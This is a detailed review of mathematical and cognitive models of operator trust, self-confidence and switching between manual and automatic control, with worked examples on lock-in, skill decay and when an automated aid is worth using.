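The paper gives the noise variance for the sound condition as 0.1, but this is almost certainly the standard deviation, which matters to anyone rebuilding the model. The paper sets one threshold at 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise in preference and gives its value as 0.27. Preference combines two noise terms, so its noise has a standard deviation of √(2σ²). For the threshold to equal 0.27, σ must be 0.1, which makes the variance 0.01. A second threshold, five times the standard deviation and printed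 as 0.7, gives the same result. With a variance of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.27, simulated operators would change mode every few steps, which real operators did not do.

Gao and Lee's value for s has the same problem as Raeth and Reising's reuse of the 1992 coefficients. Gao and Lee took 0.5 from Lee and Moray, whose steps lasted six minutes, and applied it to several steps within a four-minute trial.

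### Which parts of the model matter

Gao and Lee also changed one parameter at a time in the condition where the full model's fit was 79%, and the results are more informative than the overall fit.

| Change to the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Belief follows visible capability at once (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Belief hardly follows capability (b₁ = 100) | 35% |
| No inertia in trust or self-confidence (s = 1) | 77% |
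| Trust and self-confidence ignore capability (s = 0) | 38% |
| No noise | 48% |
| No switching threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| Very high switching threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |

Inertia in trust is one of the best-known findings in this field, but removing it from the model worsened the fit by only two percentage points. Removing the delay in belief slightly improved the fit. Gao and Lee kept b₁ at 2 because the plant's display was not perfectly transparent, which is a reasonable argument but isn't based on the fit.

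These tests do not show that operators respond without delay. With b₁ at 2 and s at 0.5, belief and trust each weight the old value and the new one equally. If either delay is removed, the other still delays the switch, as does the threshold. Researchers can't tell from use of the automation alone whether an operator is slow to notice a change or slow to adjust their trust after noticing it. A researcher who needs to know should ask operators to rate belief and trust separately.

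The fit does depend on the threshold, and it collapses when the threshold is set too low or too high. Part of the reason is that most operators spent a whole trial in one mode, so any version of the model that switches within trials predicts intermediate shares of use, which hardly any operators had. A score of 6% is therefore weak evidence about whether that version got the timing of switches right across trials. It does show that the model needs something that keeps operators in one mode. That could be a threshold, but a habit of deciding once at the start of a trial might work as well, and Gao and Lee did not test it.

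The initial bias matters only when it strongly favours automatic control. The model still explained 75% of the variance when the simulated operators began with a strong bias towards manual control, but only 29% when they began with a strong bias towards automatic. Every trial began in automatic, so simulated operators with a low opinion of the controller soon corrected it, but those with a low opinion of their own skill did not. The real operators evidently did not start with so low an opinion of their own skill.

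### Lock-in as a simulation

Gao and Lee could not test lock-in to manual control with the experiment, so they used a simulation. The simulated automation outperformed the operator when it worked, did worse than the operator during a fault, and then recovered. In one version, operators could always see how well the automation was performing, and in the other they could see this only while using it. Manual capability stayed constant and visible throughout.

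The two groups behaved alike until the controller recovered. The operators who could see it went back to automatic after a delay, while many of the others stayed in manual. Gao and Lee suggest this difference could explain why trust in Lee and Moray's pump recovered only partly, while people in two other studies went back to automation promptly after failures.

The explanation is plausible, but the orange juice data do not test it. Gao and Lee treated the automation as always visible when they fitted those data, so the equation for what operators can't see never applied to the automation. It did apply to manual control, but the data hardly constrained it. Changing b₀ from its medium value to a very low or very high one worsened the fit by about 5% in one condition and made no difference in the other three. The 74 to 79% therefore supports the account of how operators respond to what they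 can see. The prediction that they will stay in manual when they can't see the automation follows from the model's assumptions. The two kinds of study that Gao and Lee contrast also differed in their tasks. An experiment that varied only what operators could see from manual mode would be a much better test.

Another practical limit is that the model needs the capability of both modes as an input. In the experiment, this came from the timing and size of the faults. A plant manager would have to estimate how well each operator runs the process by hand and how well the controller would do in the same conditions. From those estimates, the manager could already tell which mode was better. The model would add a forecast of when the operator might switch modes.

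### A model that does the task itself

Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task*, avoided this limit by building a simulated operator that steers. The operator keeps a vehicle on a line that scrolls down a screen, either by steering with the arrow keys or by letting an automatic controller steer, and presses the space bar to switch between the two modes. Only some commands reach the vehicle. The experimenters set the percentage that did so separately for each mode, at one of five levels from 30 to 70%, which gave 25 combinations. Sixty-three people steered for 40 seconds in each combination.

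Operators used automatic control more when it was more reliable and when manual control was less reliable. They switched most often when both modes were poor. This last result fits the idea that people leave a mode because it is failing, even if they have no reason to expect the other to work better.

Morita and colleagues wrote their model in ACT-R, a general simulation of human thought that includes how long people take to see things and press keys. The model chooses among simple rules such as "steer left" or "switch to automatic", and each rule has a value that it updates after a reward:

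value(n) = value(n−1) + 0.2 × (reward(n) − value(n−1))

This has the same form as Gao and Lee's update for a visible mode, with b₁ at 5. The difference is that the new information comes from a reward, which depends on whether the vehicle is on the line when the simulated driver looks, rather than from being told how capable each mode is.

The standard version explained only 46% of the variance in automatic use across the 25 combinations. Key presses take time, so the manual rules ran less often and collected fewer rewards, and the model's choices hardly responded to how reliable manual control was. Morita and colleagues made the reward depend on the distance the vehicle had travelled since the last one, which raised the explained variance to 79%. They then added a gate that lets the driver change modes only if the remembered value of the new mode is at least as high as that of the current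 one. They equate the remembered value of automatic control with trust and that of manual control with self-confidence. With both changes, the model explained 94.5% of the variance in automatic use and 97% of the variance in how well people kept to the line.

Each remembered value changes only while the driver is using that mode, so in this model information about both manual and automatic control is mode-dependent. The model's success is some evidence that people choose by comparing their present experience with a memory of the other mode. It is weak evidence about lock-in, because commands kept failing, which gave people reasons to leave whichever mode they were in.

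The model was less accurate at predicting how often people switch. It explained 80% of the variance but was typically off by about six switches per combination, and it switched more than people did. Morita and colleagues suggest that adding emotions such as disappointment might help. A simpler remedy might be a threshold that requires a clear difference between the two values before a switch. The model's gate opens as soon as the values are equal, and Gao and Lee's simulated operators also switched too often without such a threshold.

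The 94.5% is not comparable with Gao and Lee's 79%. Morita and colleagues fitted averages over 63 people in each combination, which smooths out individual choices, while Gao and Lee fitted a whole distribution from six people, trial by trial.

Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, used ACT-R differently, to model people who could call on an automated assistant in a visual search task with drone displays. Their model stores past episodes and uses them to estimate the assistant's reliability. Its estimates resembled the ratings people gave. Morita and colleagues object that recalling episodes takes too long for steering, but an operator with minutes to decide has time for it.

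### When operators stop looking

In all these models, an operator using automatic control keeps receiving evidence about the controller. But people who rely on automation often stop checking it, which human-factors researchers call complacency. Farrell and Lewandowsky's *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a neural network (a program that learns links between inputs and responses) that reproduces this decline in monitoring. The network also reproduces how complacency changes with task complexity and with how much the automation's reliability varies, and what happens when the system hands control back to the operator from time to time.

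Gao and Lee fairly criticize such a network for connecting inputs to outputs without explaining the operator's trust or self-confidence. It also deals with how well people monitor, not which mode they choose. But their own model, extended decision field theory, leaves out how monitoring changes with trust, because b₁ depends on the display and stays the same however much the operator trusts the controller. If people look less at automation they trust, as Muir and Moray found, b₁ should rise with trust. An operator in automatic could then miss a slow decline in the controller even though the evidence was on the screen, and the model would predict that the operator switches to manual earlier than they actually would.

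### Predicting one person

A supervisor usually wants to know what a particular operator will do. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a separate model to each of 16 people in a driving simulator. The car could drive itself without error, though the drivers didn't know this, and construction zones made parts of the route harder. Each driver's trust, perceived risk and workload followed an equation of this form:

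trust(k+1) = a × trust(k) + b × difficulty(k) + c

The driver uses the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below a second, or workload is above a third. The model has 12 parameters, three for each of these states plus the three thresholds, and about eight minutes of driving is enough to estimate them.

The model predicted the right mode more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers, but this result overstates its success. For three of the 13, the fitted model never crossed a threshold, so it predicted no change of mode. It was right 100% of the time for two of these three drivers because they never changed mode.

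Jeevanandam and Jain then took the seven drivers whom the model described best, fitted it to the first half of each drive and used it to predict the second half. Accuracy stayed above 80% for four drivers. For the other three it was 67, 41 and 36%, the last two worse than chance. The result for one of the four was impressive, because the model predicted all three of the driver's takeovers in the second half from about five minutes of driving and seven sets of ratings. For another driver the model failed partly because workload had not varied in the first half, so it could not learn how workload affected that driver's choices.

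This model leaves out self-confidence and updates trust the same way whether or not the driver is using the automation, so it can't produce lock-in through hidden evidence. It also has a single threshold for each state, whereas Gao and Lee use two with a gap between them. The same trust, risk and workload therefore always give the same mode, whichever mode the driver was in before. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to make the updates depend on the mode in use.

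Other later models predict trust but not the choice of mode. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes one by Guo and Yang that outperformed both Lee and Moray's equation and a model by Xu and Dudek. Xu and Dudek's model infers trust in a robot partly from how often its supervisor intervenes. In Guo and Yang's model, each success adds a fixed amount to a running total, α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to another, β. Predicted trust is α / (α + β).

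In this model, each new outcome changes trust less as experience accumulates. If both totals start at 1, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 2, then a failure after ten successes lowers trust from 0.92 to 0.79. After 100 successes, it lowers trust only from 0.99 to 0.97. In Gao and Lee's model, by contrast, a given fault closes the same fraction of the gap between belief and reality on the hundredth trial as on the first. Guo and Yang's result suggests that a fixed rate of learning may be wrong for people with long experience of one controller. But they assume that the automation's ability never changes and that its performance is known after every task, so their model does not cover an operator who has stopped using it. There is not yet a good basis for ranking the models, because the comparison did not include Gao and Lee's, and neither Morita and colleagues nor Jeevanandam and Jain tested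 theirs on the orange juice data.

### Do beliefs move smoothly?

According to Gao and Lee's belief equation, an operator's belief should change a little at every step unless it already matches what the operator sees. This can be tested with ratings. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) analyzed 7,200 trials from an earlier study, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each trial, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in the future.

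In 67.3% of the trials, the rating did not change. Averaged over everyone, ratings moved about half as far as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The ratings that did change moved 95% as far as the rule requires. The average is therefore largely a mixture of no movement and nearly full movement, though it looks like steady, cautious learning. People were more likely to change their rating when the result differed more from what they expected.

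The same thing could have happened in the juice plant. If six operators each lower their trust abruptly, but on different trials, their average will decline smoothly. A model with inertia will fit that average well but be wrong about each operator, so it may not predict when a particular person will switch.

A person's belief can change while their rating stays the same, because people round their answers, get tired of the question, or see no point in moving a slider by two points. Biswas and colleagues also compared 18 models of how individual ratings change over a ten-trial task. A model with no updating fitted best in 35.5% of the sequences that they could classify. To test these classifications, they generated artificial data from seven of the models and checked whether the fitting procedure picked the right one. It did so in 60% of cases for the no-update model, 48% for a model with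 a threshold, and only 4 to 16% for models of gradual learning, which give new evidence a fixed or fading weight. Ten ratings from one person are too few to show how that person learns, even when they see the result of every trial.

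## How the mode in use hides evidence about the other

An operator who has switched a controller off sees no results from it. Lee and See describe a loop in which operators who distrust the automation are unlikely to use it, so they learn little about what it can do and have no reason to trust it more. They still distrust it the next time they choose, which is how many of Gao and Lee's simulated operators got stuck in manual.

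Lee and See point out that high trust can also reinforce itself, because operators check trusted automation less and so may keep trusting it more even when occasional faults occur. Bainbridge warns that operators will not monitor a controller effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The controller can also hide a developing fault. If a tank starts to leak, for example, a controller that holds the level steady will pump in more liquid, and the level will look normal until the pump can no longer keep up.

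How much operators miss depends on what else they have to do. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people whose only job was to watch the automation detected almost all its failures. In others, people who had several tasks and highly reliable automation detected failures less well, and so did experienced pilots. Lee and See also mention the more charitable explanation that someone with limited attention may do best to check rarely on something that rarely fails. That defence requires independent evidence that the controller is reliable, because an operator who hardly looks can't infer this from having noticed no faults.

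Complacency is easier to interrupt than disuse. A large enough fault will burn the milk or stop the pump, which even an inattentive operator will notice. An operator in manual sees no such sign when a technician repairs the controller.

### Which automation operators can judge while ignoring it

Distrust can keep operators from seeing how well automation works only if the automation is mode-dependent, like a pump controller, whose performance they can observe only while using it. Lee and See contrast such a controller with a display that cues possible targets. An operator who distrusts the display can ignore its cue, search the image themselves, and then check whether the cue was in the right place. Lee and See suggest that this difference may help explain why people tend to use automatic controllers either all the time or not at all.

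Automation that gives advice falls between the two. A route planner shows its suggestion whether or not the driver takes it, so the driver can judge whether it looks sensible. But a driver who takes another road doesn't find out how long the suggested one would have taken. Operators who ignore advice can properly test it only if they learn the right answer anyway, as when a later laboratory result settles a diagnosis.

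Even with a cueing display, people who rely on the cues can fail to notice its misses, because they would have to search for the missed targets themselves. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on doctors who use AI, including an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. A reader who misses a cancer because no prompt appeared gets no sign at the time that the AI has failed. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening. Still, because operators can judge a cueing display while ignoring its cues, it protects them against unjustified distrust much better than against complacency.

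### What one early failure can do

A sensible operator can easily give up good automation, as a small calculation shows. Suppose manual control succeeds 70% of the time, which the operator knows, and the automation succeeds 80% of the time, which they don't know. Their belief about the automation is a Beta(3,1) distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate using two counts. The estimated rate is the first count divided by the total, here 3/4 or 75%. Each success adds one to the first count and each failure adds one to the second, so someone who started with no opinion, Beta(1,1), and saw two successes in training would have this belief.

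The operator always uses whichever mode looks better.

| Results so far | Counts | Estimate for automation | Next mode | Chance of getting here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1 | 75% | Automatic | 100% |
| Failure | 3, 2 | 60% | Manual | 20% |
| Success | 4, 1 | 80% | Automatic | 80% |
| Success, failure | 4, 2 | 67% | Manual | 16% |
| Success, success | 5, 1 | 83% | Automatic | 64% |

The two rows that end in manual add up to a 36% chance that the operator abandons the better mode within two uses. Operators learn nothing new about the automation while using manual control, so their estimate of it stays at 60% or 67% and they never go back.

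An operator who starts with two successes keeps using the automation after one failure, which lowers the estimate to 71%, but stops after two in a row. If the calculation continues indefinitely, about 55% of operators eventually stop using the automation for good, and roughly two-thirds of those do so within the first two uses. Early results matter most because the operator has few others to weigh against them.

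After a failure on the first use, the operator's estimate of 60% in this example is correct given what they believed before. But by the same belief, there is still a 35% chance that the automation is better than manual control. An operator with only one task left should switch to manual. With a thousand tasks left, a few more trials would do little harm compared with using the worse mode for the rest. By always picking the mode that looks better now, the operator ignores what they could learn from another trial.

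### How similar operators end up far apart

Suppose a colleague saw only one success in training instead of two. Their belief is Beta(2,1), which gives an estimate of 67%, so they never engage the automation. With one more success, they would have had a 45% chance of using it permanently.

Two operators who start with identical beliefs can also end up with very different estimates of the automation's reliability. If the automation succeeds on one operator's first few uses and fails on the other's first use, the first may collect hundreds of results and reach an estimate near 80%, while the second stays at 60% after a single failure. A researcher who met them a year later might think one was naturally more trusting. Lee and See suggest that feedback of this kind may explain some of the large differences in trust between individuals.

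There is some experimental evidence that a bad start has lasting effects. Lee and See cite a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which low initial reliability led to lower trust and reliance even after reliability had improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then fell. The study was about traffic information from a car navigation system, which drivers can partly check without following it, so hidden evidence may not be the whole explanation. People may also give first impressions extra weight.

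### Why underestimates persist

If the automation in the example really succeeded only 60% of the time, the operator's initial estimate of 75% would be too high. They would start by using it, and its failures would bring the estimate down. They would be certain to switch to manual eventually, after about six uses on average. An operator who wrongly comes to think that a good controller is poor gets no such correction, because they have stopped using it.

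Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. Denrell and March therefore question the habit of attributing resistance to change to personality or culture. An operator who seems stubborn about a new controller may be avoiding it because of a single bad experience.

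They also found that slow, imprecise or forgetful learning reduces the bias. The inertia of trust can therefore be useful just after a controller has failed, though it looks like a defect just after a repair. If the operator's estimate had fallen only to 72% after the first failure, the operator would have tried again. However, slow learners also persist longer with automation that really is poor.

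This bias can appear even if operators only use a mode less after a bad start, rather than giving it up completely. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considered a learner sampling an option whose results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner sees two results, then ten more if those two average above zero, but only one more if they average below. On average, the mean of all the results a learner has seen is then −0.141, and 59% of learners end up with a negative impression.

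The bias arises even though the learner averages the results correctly. If the first two results average +1, ten further results bring the expected final average down to 1/6, but if the first two average −1, a single further result brings it up only to −2/3. An operator who restricts a controller to quiet periods after a poor start may likewise keep too low an opinion of it, despite using it every week. The bias is larger when results vary more, so operators will underrate an erratic controller more than a steady one with the same average performance.

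Learners who follow Bayes' rule do better, because they allow for how few results they have seen. Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average across many learners. But when results and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most of these learners still end up with opinions below that average, balanced by a minority with higher ones. A survey could therefore find that most of a plant's operators underrate a new controller even if they all followed Bayes' rule.

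The bias reverses if a good start leads people to collect less evidence. With the sample sizes swapped, to one more result after a good start and ten after a bad one, the learner's final average is +0.141 instead of −0.141. Denrell does not discuss monitoring, but operators who look less at automation they trust are collecting evidence in this way. The same operator could therefore underrate a controller while deciding whether to engage it and overrate it once it is running.

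### How general the result is

Mathematicians call this kind of problem a two-armed bandit, after slot machines. The learner repeatedly chooses between two options and sees a result only from the one chosen. Learning is incomplete if there is some chance that the learner picks the better option only a finite number of times in an endless run of choices. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that always choosing the option that looks better carries this risk, including for learners with Beta beliefs like those in the example.

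Their proof concerns a stream of people who each make one choice after seeing all the earlier results, much like shifts of plant operators who share a log. The log gives them more evidence than any one operator would have, but if every shift uses the mode it favours, the whole crew can still settle on the worse one. Mild optimism does not remove this risk and pessimism does not help, but even a small share of sufficiently optimistic people can greatly reduce the losses.

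Training in both modes does not always prevent operators from settling on the worse one. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarises results showing that this failure can have a substantial probability even when learners start with many samples of each option. Francetich and Kreps (2023) explain in *Choosing a good toolkit II* that even a person who plans ahead and follows the best possible strategy may settle on the worse option if they value present rewards more than future ones. Each trial means giving up something now, and at some point another one isn't worth it. An operator may therefore be in the worse mode without having decided badly.

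These theorems show that lock-in can happen without prejudice or faulty reasoning. They don't show how common it is in control rooms, where work is less uniform than in a bandit problem. Banihashem and colleagues note that always choosing the better-looking option works well under some strong assumptions, for instance when circumstances vary widely and results in one situation help predict results in others. An operator who normally prefers manual might engage the controller during a busy spell because they have no hands free, and so get evidence they weren't looking for. How much they can learn from it about quiet periods depends on how similarly the controller behaves in both.

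### When manual skill fades

The bandit calculation also assumes that each mode's success rate stays the same, but manual skill fades with disuse. Bainbridge argues that knowledge of the process fades too. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and they recall this knowledge more easily if they use it often. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring many automated plants, and Bainbridge worried that those plants were "riding on their skills", which the next generation of operators would not have.

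Suppose, with invented figures, that automatic control succeeds 80% of the time and a practised operator succeeds 85% of the time by hand. The operator stays in automatic, and their manual success rate falls by one percentage point a month. The two modes are equal after five months, and after ten the operator's manual success rate is only 75%. Automatic is now the better choice for the next task, but it may be the worse choice for the next year if two weeks of practice would bring the operator back to 85%. A short trial of manual control measures the operator's current skill but gives little evidence of how quickly practice would restore it.

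Such a trial can also make operators look less skilled than they are. Bainbridge reports that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who switch suddenly from automatic haven't had this preparation, and may not be able to tell whether an odd response comes from the plant or from their own misjudgement. If they take over only when the automation is performing poorly, all their recent experience of manual control will come from difficult conditions.

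Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, study a decision-maker with a related problem. Each opportunity they accept gives them information that makes their next judgement more precise, but a single rejection resets their information to a baseline. An operator's feel for the current state of a process is also easily lost, so alternating briefly between modes may not build up much knowledge of either.

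### How much skill people lose

Evidence from pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different levels of automation. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the aviation findings show that automation leaves hand-flying skills largely intact but weakens pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

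*Flying the Needles*, which tested 126 airline pilots on a manually flown instrument approach, is less reassuring about hand-flying. Fleet type predicted precision better than any other variable, and long-haul pilots did worse. But long-haul pilots both use a lot of automation and make only a few flights a month, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the autopilot from that of flying less often.

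People also forget how to use the automation. *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight management system work and interact appeared more vulnerable than other knowledge. An operator who has spent a year in manual may therefore find even a good controller awkward at first and blame it. However, the groups were small, and the differences did not depend only on time away.

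The most prominent recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI software highlights possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in procedures done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

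This before-and-after comparison had no control group. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists several published objections, including that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. The study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though arguably both should have if the doctors had lost skill.

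Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
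|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before to after in either the inexperienced or the experienced group. But the range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The doctors also did many procedures without AI in the final phase, so if they lost skill briefly and regained it with practice, the average might not show the loss.

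*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on a Japanese centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. In 4,712 matched patients seen over three years, detection without AI did not decline. This is encouraging for workplaces that mix the two modes, but it is weaker evidence about people who always work with AI, because unassisted procedures continued at the centre throughout.

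Studies of students mostly concern skills that people fail to acquire. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, and those who asked for AI help did worse after the experimenters removed it. They chose to ask, so they may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower in a later exam without it. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues warn that this result is sensitive to how the analysis allows for the small number of student groups. They also point out that people who have lost no ability may still do worse without a tool because it was useful. To find a loss, researchers need to compare people's unassisted performance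 with their own earlier performance, or with that of similar people who never had the tool.

*The enrichment paradox* tries to estimate how fast people forget in four fields, and its fastest rate is about 25 times its slowest. The estimates include the disputed Polish and mathematics results. The aviation rate comes from a figure on pilots' situational awareness, but the paper explains the slow forgetting by saying that motor skills decay slowly. A supervisor can't rely on such a rate to work out how long an operator can stay in automatic before manual control stops being the better choice.

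## Judging whether an operator is stuck in the wrong mode

An operator who has run a pump by hand for a year may be stuck in manual, or may be right to stay there. A supervisor needs to work out which mode is better for this operator and this job before asking why the operator doesn't change. An operator with good reason to use manual control isn't stuck, even if they know little about the controller.

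### Which mode is better

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for one common task, detecting failures. It compares the expected value of leaving the decision to the person with that of leaving it to the machine. The result depends on how often failures occur, how often the person and the machine each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and how much benefit right decisions bring and how much harm wrong ones do.

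Suppose, with invented figures, that a person misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. The automation misses only 2% of failures but raises false alarms on 10% of the other checks. A miss costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 5, and a correct decision costs nothing. If 2% of checks involve a real failure, the expected losses per check are:

person: 0.02 × 0.10 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.445

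automation: 0.02 × 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.10 × 5 = 0.530

The person does better, but if failures rise to 5% of checks, the automation does better, with a loss of 0.58 against the person's 0.74. The losses are equal when the failure rate is about 3%. So an operator who trusts their own eyes in a new plant and a colleague who leaves detection to the automation in an old one could both be right.

The same figures show why people turn alarms off. When 2% of checks involve a failure, only one in six of the automation's alarms is real. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because nobody considered the rarity of the condition when setting the alarm. In this example, an operator would do better to ignore the alarm and rely on their own checks.

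Many tasks have a simple success rate, which makes the modes easier to compare, but the operator must also count the output lost in switching. Suppose an operator succeeds 70% of the time by hand, the automation succeeds 80% of the time, and setting it up loses as much output as three successful tasks. The operator then gains an average of 0.1 successes per task, so switching increases total output only if more than 30 tasks remain. With 20 tasks left before a shutdown, the operator should stay in manual even if they know the automation succeeds more often.

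The success rates for manual and automatic control have to come from similar conditions. If operators engage the controller mainly when the process is already going wrong, its success rate will understate how well it works. A supervisor who doesn't allow for this may conclude that an operator is right to avoid the controller.

### When an aid should go unused

The drawbacks of switching can make an operator's behaviour look irrational to the people who designed the automation. In *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kirlik (1991) analysed an experiment in which crews flew a simulated scout helicopter while sending typed commands to four other helicopters. Five of the crews had only one member, who had to stop flying to type, and the scout then coasted to a halt.

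The crews had an autopilot that was limited to 75% of the helicopter's top speed and used more fuel. The experimenters expected each person to engage it before typing and return to manual control afterwards, but none of the five did. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, and one flew almost entirely by hand. The other two used both modes but were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing than at other times.

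Kirlik's explanation starts with the time it took to engage the autopilot. Marking a destination on a map and pressing a button took the pilot 5 to 10 seconds, while most typing took only 5 to 15. Some of the commands were also urgent, and delaying them could mean losing another helicopter for the rest of the mission.

Kirlik built a model to see what a well-adapted pilot would do. In it, the autopilot earns one point per second, manual flying earns more or less depending on the pilot's skill, and the scout earns nothing while it waits. Each typing session lasts 10 seconds on average, with 40 seconds between sessions, and disengaging the autopilot takes one second. The table shows points per second, calculated from these assumptions, for a pilot who earns 40% more by hand than the autopilot does.

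| Strategy | Engaging takes 1 second | Engaging takes 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Always autopilot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always manual | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Autopilot only while typing, delay costs nothing | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| Autopilot only while typing, delay costs 5 points a second | 1.17 | 0.44 |

The real autopilot took about eight seconds to engage. With urgent commands, the designers' intended strategy would have earned less than half as much as either of the two simple strategies. A faster interface would have made the intended strategy the best of the three.

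The model also shows why a supervisor can't just compare the two modes while the pilot is flying. Under manual control, the scout stops whenever the pilot types, which is a fifth of the time. So if switching back and forth isn't worthwhile, flying by hand all the time only makes sense for a pilot who is more than 25% better than the autopilot while flying. A pilot who is 20% better would still do best to leave the autopilot on.

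Kirlik concludes that the three crews who kept to one mode may have been acting appropriately. This doesn't mean each of them had picked the right mode, which depends on how well that person flew by hand. The conclusion also depends on the penalty for a delay, which Kirlik could not measure precisely and treats as little more than a ranking of urgency. But the analysis rules out the simplest reading of the results, that people who didn't use the autopilot as intended had misjudged it. In the journal version, Kirlik (1993) makes the general point that the burden of managing automation can outweigh its benefits.

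### What a trial of the other mode is worth

These calculations require knowing how well both modes perform. An operator who has hardly used the automation doesn't know how well it performs, so they need to decide whether it's worth finding out.

Suppose an operator succeeds 70% of the time by hand. They think there is a 30% chance that the automation succeeds 85% of the time and a 70% chance that it succeeds only 60% of the time. They therefore expect it to succeed 67.5% of the time, so manual control is the better choice for the next task. If they tried the automation ten times, they would expect to lose 10 × (0.70 − 0.675), or 0.25 successes. If the trials show which rate is correct, there is a 30% chance that the operator gains 15 percentage points on every later task. The average gain is 0.045 successes per task, so six later tasks would more than make up for the expected loss.

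The operator can still choose wrongly after ten trials, however. With these beliefs, the operator should adopt the automation if it succeeds at least eight times out of ten. Good automation would do this 82% of the time, but poor automation would also do it 17% of the time. The two kinds of mistake reduce the average gain to about 0.025 successes per task, so it then takes ten further tasks to recover the successes lost, on average, during the trials.

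That is still a small loss for anyone with a month of work ahead. It becomes large if setting up the automation takes as much as in the earlier example. The trials then lose the output of three more successful tasks, and it takes about 130 further tasks to make up for them. An operator who refuses a trial near the end of a production run may have made a rough estimate of this kind.

An operator with thousands of tasks to come is making a mistake by refusing to use the automation, even though manual control looks better for each task on its own. A supervisor who asks only why the operator used manual control just now will get a sensible answer every time. It is more useful to ask how sure the operator is about the automation and how many more times they expect to do the job.

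### When people choose wrongly

Some people make choices that are hard to defend. In three experiments on visual detection with nearly 275 students, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) found that the students were biased towards relying on themselves. The students' answers suggested that they favoured automated aids over human ones, but their performance did not show this preference. Relying on oneself is a mistake only if the aid does better and the drawbacks of following it are smaller than the harm from the errors it would prevent. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, propose that cognitive, social and motivational processes can all reduce what a person and an aid achieve together.

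More recent evidence suggests that people lose the most accuracy by underusing an aid when it could help them most. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a signal detection task, with and without a diagnostic aid. The difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid varied between participants, and their accuracy was compared with that of an optimal strategy. People with the aid always fell short of the optimum, especially when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because the difference between their reliance on the aid and that of other participants was too small. A supervisor looking for disuse that greatly reduces performance should therefore start with reliable automation in difficult jobs.

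Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three errors that lead operators to choose the wrong mode. In a recognition error, the operator doesn't realise that both modes are available. In an appraisal error, the operator knows about both but misjudges how useful one of them is. In an action error, the operator knowingly picks the mode with the worse expected outcome.

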